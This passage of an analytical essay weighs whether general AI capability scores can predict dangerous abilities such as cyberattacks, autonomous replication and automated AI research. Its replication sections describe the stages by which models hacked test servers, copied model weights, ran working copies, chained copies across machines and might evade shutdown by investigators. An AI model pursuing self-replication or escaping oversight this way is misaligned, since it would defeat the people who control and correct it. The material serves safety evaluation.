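With doubling times this far apart, the ratio between horizons in two domains changes over time, so a common scale can't rely on a fixed conversion between them. If every model's horizon were always a hundred times shorter at one kind of work than at software, an evaluator could divide the software horizon by a hundred. But suppose the best models have a horizon of one hour in each of two domains today. After a year, the horizon would be about 28 hours in the faster domain and 1.6 hours in the slower one, so a conversion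 that was right at the start would be wrong by a factor of 17. This example uses the fastest and slowest doubling times among the nine benchmarks, and most pairs of domains would drift apart more slowly.

Cybersecurity is a more direct test, since breaking into computers is dangerous in itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

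Mythos Preview's seven-month cyber lead is less of a departure from its general ability than it seems, because the model was also about five months ahead of the old trend on Anthropic's general index. The two leads aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, but they suggest that perhaps two months of the cyber lead was specific to cybersecurity. The interval is wide enough that the true figure could be zero. The general score therefore captured most of the jump, but an evaluator could not tell from it which skills had improved.

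Abilities differed more clearly within cybersecurity. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which means working out how to use it to do something the program should prevent. Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploitation, and Mythos Preview did much better on these than GPT-5.5. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies began using Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had also offered those companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better ability to find flaws.

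The software library curl is a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. The seven-month lead therefore describes about half of what an attack requires.

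Versions of a model that share a name can have different capability profiles. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Some people who doubted that Mythos Preview was a leap had seen results from the early version, which is also the version METR put on its time-horizon chart.

### Thresholds in several domains

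Developers set separate thresholds for different dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for machine learning research. In an October 2026 report, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the biological and cyber thresholds. It also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and its general index, the GCI, was rising steadily.

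One model could get opposite answers for different dangers even if a single scale captured its abilities, so this case doesn't confirm the objection. If the biological threshold requires a score of 140 and the research threshold 170, a model at 150 with no unusual strengths crosses only the first. Besides, the research finding was about the pace of Google's progress, and a steady pace doesn't show what Argon itself can do.

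The general index could not have helped much with the other two decisions, because nobody has published the GCI score at which a model becomes useful for making a biological weapon. Google therefore assessed each danger separately.

Those separate assessments also have limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and cites similar admissions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. When Google can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the reason may be the model's ability, the limits of the tests, or both.

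### How many abilities the benchmarks reveal

Defenders of a common scale can reply that a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

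Researchers have looked for separate abilities with factor analysis, which tries to explain correlations between tests with a small number of hidden abilities, called factors. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied it to 96 model configurations (one model run at several levels of reasoning effort counts as several) with results on all twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The largest component accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. In random data of the same shape, the largest component would rarely account for more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. The second component accounted for only 0.9, less than random data can produce, so Zhu's rule kept just one factor.

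*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. According to Zhu's review of earlier work, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, but Burnell and colleagues found three, and Maimon and colleagues found eight.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 |
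| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

The studies with more tests found more factors. Some of this difference arises because Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule than Zhu's for deciding how many factors to keep. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method and chose four abilities after trying every number from one to 12. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

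Zhu's rule can yield a single factor even if a dangerous skill varies independently of everything else, as long as few of the benchmarks test that skill. Suppose one of the twelve benchmarks tested an ability unrelated to the other eleven. That ability would account for exactly one benchmark's worth of variation. A component had to account for about 1.6 to count as a second factor, so the rule would have discarded the ability as noise.

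### Old models and new ones

The high correlations are also partly due to comparing models of very different ages. Height predicts reading ability well among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and have had more schooling, but it predicts very little among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, released six years apart, will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that include both. Two abilities that improve at quite different rates will still look like one in such data, because newer models are better at both.

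Among the models Zhu studied, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's results that release date could predict, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes a similar adjustment for model size. Zhu reports that this adjustment lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remains after both adjustments, but it is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

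Safety evaluators mostly need to compare models of similar age, because they already know that this month's model is more capable than one from 2023. They want to know whether it has an unusual strength compared with last month's model, and correlations across many years are weak evidence of that.

### Predicting a test the model has not taken

A better test of a common scale is whether it predicts results its builder has not seen. Zhu tried this with four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, hiding one at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Release timing and model scale alone accounted for only 46%.

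Using three factors instead of the average gave a real but small improvement with linear methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. For general purposes, a single number loses fairly little.

Predictions from the single average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores are spread). If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of predictions miss by more than that. An evaluator can ignore an error of this size when a model is far below a threshold, but not when the threshold is half a standard deviation away.

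The experiment was also easier than the problem safety evaluators face. Whenever Zhu hid one of the four professional benchmarks, the other three stayed among the eleven used for the prediction. Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. A general index may contain no benchmark as similar to making a weapon or evading investigators as those four were to one another.

### Why scores rise together

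Whether the correlation extends to untested tasks depends on what causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and companies pay to develop all of those abilities.

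Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found one component that captured about half of the variation in its data and a second that was only borderline significant. Nearly all the models at one end of the second component were versions of Claude, which were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

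In the deep world, a common score would be informative even about dangerous tasks that no benchmark resembles, but in the contingent world it would be informative only about the work that developers pay to improve. A dangerous skill that no company trained for would lag behind the index there, so the score would exaggerate the danger. A skill that a company had special reason to develop could be ahead of the index. AI research is one such skill, since an AI company benefits directly from a model that is good at it.

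Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. But outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

### Placing a dangerous task on the scale

An evaluator could also keep the single score and measure how hard the dangerous task is. If models of many different strengths attempt the task, the evaluator can use their results to place its difficulty on the same scale, as an index does for any other benchmark. The evaluator then has evidence for the required score, whereas METR had to choose 20 hours by judgment. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* did something close to this for its cyber index, fitting 34 cyber benchmarks together with the general ones.

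This works only if the task is safe to run and some models partly succeed at it. Running a real attack on a hospital would be unsafe and unethical, so evaluators use a simulated version and have to argue that it is about as hard as the real one.

A difficulty estimate is also reliable for a new model only if that model resembles the ones used to make the estimate. Suppose every model tested so far is five points weaker at the required skill than its general score suggests, because no developer has trained for it. A task that requires an ability of 150 for a 50% chance of success will then appear to require a general score of 155. A company then trains a model for this skill, giving it an ability of 155 at the skill but a general score of only 145. At a slope of 0.1, its predicted success rate is 27%, but its actual rate is 62%. An evaluator relying on the prediction would mistakenly clear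 the model, even though the difficulty estimate was correct for every earlier model.

An evaluator could find the error by running the new model on the task, but would then no longer need the common score to judge this model. The task's position on the scale remains useful for future models, as long as companies don't change what they train for.

### Tasks that need several abilities at once

A low score is more informative about broad tasks than about narrow ones. Suppose a task has two parts, each with difficulty 155 and slope 0.1, and a model has to succeed at both. If the parts are independent, a model with an ability of 150 at each part passes each 38% of the time and both 14% of the time. A model with abilities of 160 and 140 has the same average but passes both only 11% of the time (62% of 18%), because its strength at one part doesn't make up for its weakness at the other.

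This holds generally under the logistic formula. When the parts are equally hard, among models with the same average ability, the one with equal ability on every part has the best chance of passing them all. The shared score therefore sets a ceiling on the chance of success. An evaluator can use this ceiling to rule the task out without knowing the model's ability profile, which is what L2 requires.

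The ceiling exists only if the score averages just the abilities that the task needs, but general indices include others too. Suppose a model scores 150 on an index that averages ten abilities. The dangerous task needs only three of them, and the model scores 160 on each of those and about 146 on average on the other seven. An evaluator using the index score would expect the model to pass all three parts of the task 5% of the time, while the true figure is 24%. The evaluator would underestimate the model because poor results on abilities the task doesn't need, such as answering questions about images, lowered its index score.

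A model may also get help with the parts of a task it can't do. If an attacker's model could exploit flaws but not find them, the attacker could use another tool to find them. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. An autonomous AI could similarly call on other models or hire people. The ceiling on what a model can do therefore depends on the best combination of helpers it can reach, which will usually score higher than the model alone.

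The reply therefore protects the argument from level better for some thresholds than for others. A model would need nearly every ability that Anthropic's research scientists and engineers use to replace all of them, so a low score is good evidence that it can't replace them. Anthropic's rate threshold doesn't require such breadth, because a model might speed up the research considerably by excelling at one slow step, even if a general index placed it well below a human researcher.

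### A separate score for each domain

An evaluator can keep some of the profile by giving each model several scores. Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on other tests.

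The gaps Epoch AI has measured for well-known models are modest. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude do better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and worse on mathematics. But for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, which is less than a month of progress at 14 points a year. The ten-point gaps in the two-model example are extreme by comparison. Epoch AI's results are good evidence that a general score is a reasonable guide to mathematics. However, developers work hard on mathematics and the index contains many tests of it, so the results are less reassuring about skills that get little attention from developers and are rarely tested in the index. The general ECI, for example, includes almost no cyber benchmarks.

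Domain scores are also less precise, because each relies on fewer results. Mythos Preview's lead on the cyber index had a 90% interval ten months wide, while the interval for o3's general score covered a little under three months of progress. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a score in mathematics or software, so one odd result can make a model look unusually strong in that domain.

These scores also cannot show that one domain is advancing faster than the others, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a company's domain score moving from below its general score to above it. But if all leading models improved at hacking twice as fast as at everything else for three years, the scaling would remove the difference. Applying the argument from pace to one dangerous domain would require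 an index with its own fixed unit.

A domain score also averages the skills within the domain. The cyber index, for example, combined tests of exploitation with a few tests of other skills. An evaluator can divide cybersecurity further, into finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network unnoticed. Each division shows more of the model's strengths and weaknesses but leaves fewer results for estimating each score. If a skill is narrow enough, the only relevant results are the model's attempts at the dangerous task or a close imitation of it, and an evaluator can read those directly without an index.

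## Autonomous replication judged by score and by its component tasks

Autonomous replication is a good case for testing the objection, because researchers can divide it into parts and try each one safely. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides it into four. An AI system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), obtain computing power, get a copy running on it, and keep that copy running. Money matters for the second part, since the simplest way to get computing power is to pay for it. The last part has no natural end, because a cloud company, a fraud investigator or the police might try to shut the copy down at any time.

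An agent could also do without the weights by paying for access to a model running on someone else's computers, though it would then depend on the company providing that access. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signals in the Noise* that the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers, where unusual traffic could reveal such an agent. As of June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real case of an AI system operating outside human control.

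### From 20 hours to a verdict on replication

In November 2025, METR concluded that if OpenAI's models stayed on trend over the next six months, they would be unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources needed to replicate. METR based this conclusion on its 20-hour bound on time horizons.

That step required considerable judgment, because METR's tasks cover only part of the threat. They test machine learning, cybersecurity and software setup, all of which a replicating AI would need, but not earning money, passing a bank's identity checks or dealing with an opponent who reacts. Even on the technical side, METR's closest example of a 20-hour task was keeping a language model running when hardware fails, and METR had not built that task.

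METR doubts that a model could evade investigators because the work is complex and because benchmarks differ from the real world. Both reasons imply that the parts METR didn't test are harder than the software work it did test.

### The parts tested separately

RepliBench, AISI's replication benchmark, has 20 tasks, including simplified versions of buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

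General ability rose over much the same period. On AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The fact that both rose together is only weak evidence that a general score can predict replication skills, since almost all AI abilities improved over those years.

The differences between the component tasks are more informative. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy running and to keep their access. They were therefore strongest in an area that METR's suite leaves out, and weaker at technical work closer to what the suite covers. This counts against assuming that everything outside the suite is harder. It doesn't refute METR, because the RepliBench tasks are simplified, and AISI warns that a model that passes them might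 fail at the real-world versions.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) used five much smaller tasks, such as copying a program file, making a program restart itself, and placing a copy on a neighboring test machine. The models copied program code, not their own weights, and no task involved money or acquiring computing power. Eight models together passed 26 of 40 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each.

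That ranking is weak evidence of ability. GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take people more than two hours, so it is unlikely that three of these short exercises were too hard for it. Each model had one attempt per task, and the instructions were deliberately indirect. A misunderstanding or a refusal would have looked the same as inability. The benchmark's overall score doesn't isolate ability either, because it also rewards speed and low resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

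### The parts in sequence

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that current systems could not combine the capabilities needed for loss of control in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of part of that sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They had each model break into a deliberately vulnerable server, transfer a model's files to it and start a working copy there. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

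| Model | Took control of the server | Transferred the files | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 81% | 33% |

Every model could already break into these easy targets, so nearly all the progress was in the later stages. AISI had found in 2025 that getting a copy running was a weak point, but Opus 4.6 did it in four runs out of five.

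The order of the models agrees only partly with their time horizons. GPT-5 (214 minutes), Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) come in the same order on both measures. But Opus 4, which has a shorter horizon than GPT-5, did slightly better here, with two successes in 36 runs against none in 47. The horizons would also have predicted the size of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 poorly. Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.2 doublings longer. With the slope implied by GPT-5's figures, METR's curve would raise Opus 4.5's 16% success rate to about 27%, or to 60% if Opus 4.6's horizon were 66 hours, the top of its interval. Opus 4.6 actually succeeded in 81% of runs. METR's curve is shallow because it averages over tasks of the same length that differ greatly in difficulty. Success on a single task can rise much faster once a model can do the one step it had been failing.

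Success rates also differed between models of similar age. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Opus 4.6 and succeeded less than half as often. It matched Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single processor. That comparison is not quite fair, because the Qwen model could hand the copying over to a second agent with a fresh memory. GPT-5.4 also refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15%, which would be right for predicting its behavior with safeguards in place but wrong for judging what it can do.

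Air and colleagues made the test easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the model knew where to find it. Nobody tried to remove the copy, and no model had to earn anything. The Claude and GPT models copied an open Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the test would probably be finding suitable machines, since few servers on the internet have both a usable flaw and the hardware to run a model.

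The test is still relevant to METR's forecast. GPT-5.4 came out within the six months the forecast covered, and it completed a short version of the technical sequence in a third of its attempts. METR's conclusion holds only if the obstacles absent from the test, such as opponents and the need for money, are the main barriers to autonomous replication.

### Multiplying the steps

If a plan has ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To have an even chance of completing the plan, it would need a success rate of about 93% at each step.

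Opus 4.5's results show the same effect over four stages. It took control of the server in every run, transferred the files in 86% of runs, started the software in 81% of those, and got the copy to respond in 23% of the runs where the software started. The four rates average 73%, but only 16% of runs completed all four stages. An index that averaged component scores would have greatly overstated the model's ability to complete the full task.

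Those four rates multiply exactly because each one counts only the runs that passed the previous stage. Scores from separate tests, such as RepliBench's, aren't conditional in this way, so their product may not equal the rate of completing the whole plan. If a model passes each of ten steps 90% of the time, multiplying gives 35%, but this assumes that failures on different steps are independent, which separate tests can't establish. The model would complete the plan 90% of the time if its failures always fell in the same attempts, and never if they always fell in different ones.

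Component tasks also miss failures that occur between them. Air and colleagues ran a larger open model, Qwen3.5-122B, which took control of the server in 64% of runs, but the second agent that was supposed to do the copying started in only 32%. Half of the runs that took control were therefore lost at the handover to the second agent, a step that a list of component tasks might not include.

Retrying has the opposite effect. If the model can try each step twice, and the tries are independent, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its rate for the plan to 90%. Benchmark results therefore depend on how many tries the model gets. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families when it needed only one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a 7% success rate per try is enough to give a better than even chance.

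A model can retry only if it notices the failure and the failure does no lasting damage. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 90% of the time, fails harmlessly 8% of the time, and gets the model caught 2% of the time, which ends the plan. Even with unlimited retries, the model completes a ten-step plan only about 80% of the time.

The risk of losing a running copy accumulates over time. A copy with a 90% chance of surviving each month has a 28% chance of surviving a year. But if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down, the number of copies grows even if most attempts fail. At a success rate of 33%, that would take just over three attempts per copy. The 50% success rate that METR uses to define a time horizon therefore has no special significance for this danger.

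Air and colleagues observed short chains of replication. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine through three others, on three continents, without human help. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets changed along the way. The researchers had set up all of these servers for the purpose.

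### What a general score still adds

A general score adds little for steps that researchers have tested directly. Opus 4.6, for example, installed a model on an undefended server in 29 of 36 runs, so its score isn't needed to judge whether it can. The score is more useful for spotting a suspicious result, such as GPT-5's failures on SOCK, and for deciding when a test is out of date. The Claude and GPT models in the Palisade test date from March 2026 or earlier, when the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. By November it was about a work week, so the newest models would probably do better on the same test. Their hacking skills have also grown. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

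The score matters most for judging whether a model could survive for weeks against people trying to stop it, which nobody has tested realistically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a mild version of such a test, in which an automated process periodically shuts services down to free up resources. A realistic version may never exist, since *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. That review, which covers models up to mid-2025, rated the evidence on replication as "speculative" because its two studies pointed in opposite directions. It also found a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints.

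A low time horizon used to help fill that gap, since a model that loses track of a day-long project is unlikely to outwit investigators for a month. The leading models' horizons are now about twice METR's 20-hour bound, so that argument no longer applies to them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now makes replication a condition for releasing a model, so their policies don't require a new argument. In June 2026, METR still thought that limited capability did more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

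For the newest models, the case that replication is unlikely therefore rests less on their scores than on factors that a time horizon doesn't measure. Suitable machines are scarce, the strongest models run through only a few cloud providers, and people would try to shut down a copy. AISI had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by late 2025.

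## Measuring the automation of AI research directly

AI already does research work inside the companies that set the thresholds, whereas evaluators have to simulate most of what an AI would need to do to replicate itself. Without needing a common scale, the companies can ask their staff how much AI helps, count what the staff produce, and record which tasks AI agents finish alone.

### Asking the staff

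Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion in its February 2026 Risk Report, because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. It asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't do even that job, it couldn't automate AI research.

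Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five never answered the question directly and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

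The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have picked whether they put the chance at 40% or 1%. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR objected that fifteen such answers are compatible with any risk from zero to 50%. It suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

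METR also thought the survey's framing might have lowered the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether it could rule out the threshold, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could have had the same effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Developers can also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would raise the answers. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

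METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its own evaluations helped persuade it, as did the fact that people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. The direct evidence was therefore too weak to support the conclusion alone. METR also knew the model's time horizon, so a common scale helped make up for that weakness.

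METR also objected that AI can greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which better answers would not have resolved. METR's example was AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people choose the direction.

### What a fourfold gain means

In April, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers could not tell what this meant, since Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people had spent on it. A fourfold gain could mean at least three things:

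- AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this serial labor acceleration.
- AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees. This is a smaller gain, because extra people can't always divide up work that has to happen in order.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be a much smaller gain still, because some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it cheap.

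Redwood Research's own guess, held with low confidence, was a serial acceleration of about 1.55. Its formula for converting such a figure into the overall pace of AI progress is roughly

pace = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

Here L is the serial acceleration. The exponent is below one because research also depends on computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's estimate. About a third of progress comes from larger training runs, and the formula assumes that faster staff don't speed up that third.

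With L at 4, the pace is about 1.75 times normal, close to Anthropic's threshold of two. With L at 1.55, it is about 1.2 times normal. The exponent is also uncertain. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a true fourfold acceleration gives a pace from 1.3 to 2.1 times normal, so even a perfect staff survey would not settle whether the pace had reached the threshold.

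### From eight times the code to research

Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. In July Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, worked out what this implies for research. The simplest version of the calculation is

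U = M^β,

where U is the uplift to a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. AI is assumed to give no help at all with the other half of the job.

Extra code may be of little use without extra thinking. Kwa tested this by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other.

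| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't replace thinking, researchers will spend less time coding and more on the rest of the job, so an eightfold increase in code output means AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour explains the same output. The differences in coding time and speedup per hour nearly cancel. This is partly luck, because they balance best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold increase. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, and the uplift fell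 to between 2.3 and 2.7.

All these versions assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is their weakest assumption. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable work. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Researchers also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing an experiment's progress. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worth almost nothing, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6, which is about what Redwood Research had guessed.

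Kwa also assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps research most, though they may simply enjoy coding with AI. But if AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

An uplift of 2.5 gives a pace of only about 1.4 under Redwood Research's formula. Forecasters differ widely on how much uplift would double the pace.

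| Estimate | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | about 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | about 8 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

Kwa's figure is lower than Redwood Research's because it leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold covers aggregate capabilities, so Redwood Research's figure fits it better. The last row follows from Anthropic's statement that a doubling would require about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research was very skeptical of that statement, unless the fourfold figure mostly reflected a general impression among staff. Choosing a row in this table takes the same kind of judgment as choosing the time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous.

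### Who does which part of the work

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced another kind of evidence, the share of research work that AI carries out. Anthropic used Epoch AI's six-level automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

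IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

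The last figure is direct evidence about the part of Anthropic's threshold that concerns replacing all its research staff. If every task still needed a person in August, Claude had not replaced them. An index score could not show this, because nobody knows what score Claude would need to do the staff's job. However, the levels describe what Anthropic lets Claude do, and Anthropic might keep people involved in work that Claude could do alone.

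The 26% is harder to interpret. Most of the work was already at AL3, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks into AL4 within months. The share also can't be converted directly into a speedup. If AI-led tasks had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because people still spend time supervising. Claude models supplied the ratings, so any tendency to misjudge their own role would affect the whole series. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measures.

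*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. That share is now too close to its maximum to show much further change. A more useful measure is the share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute, which was about 88% in Google's October figures, according to Decrypt. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that people remain involved in the research.

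But a change counts toward the 88% whether someone spent a day on it or typed one sentence of instructions, so the figure could stay the same while human time per change fell from hours to minutes. The figure also covers only code changes, so the remaining 12% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which covers all kinds of research tasks.

### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for self-improvement in terms of a superhuman research scientist and a fivefold pace of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a more modest milestone, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. The company aims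 to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The September evidence came from real work instead of a common scale. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with an intern but not with an independent scientist. The fivefold clause concerns OpenAI's overall pace. OpenAI gave no figure for that pace and expected it to rise more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

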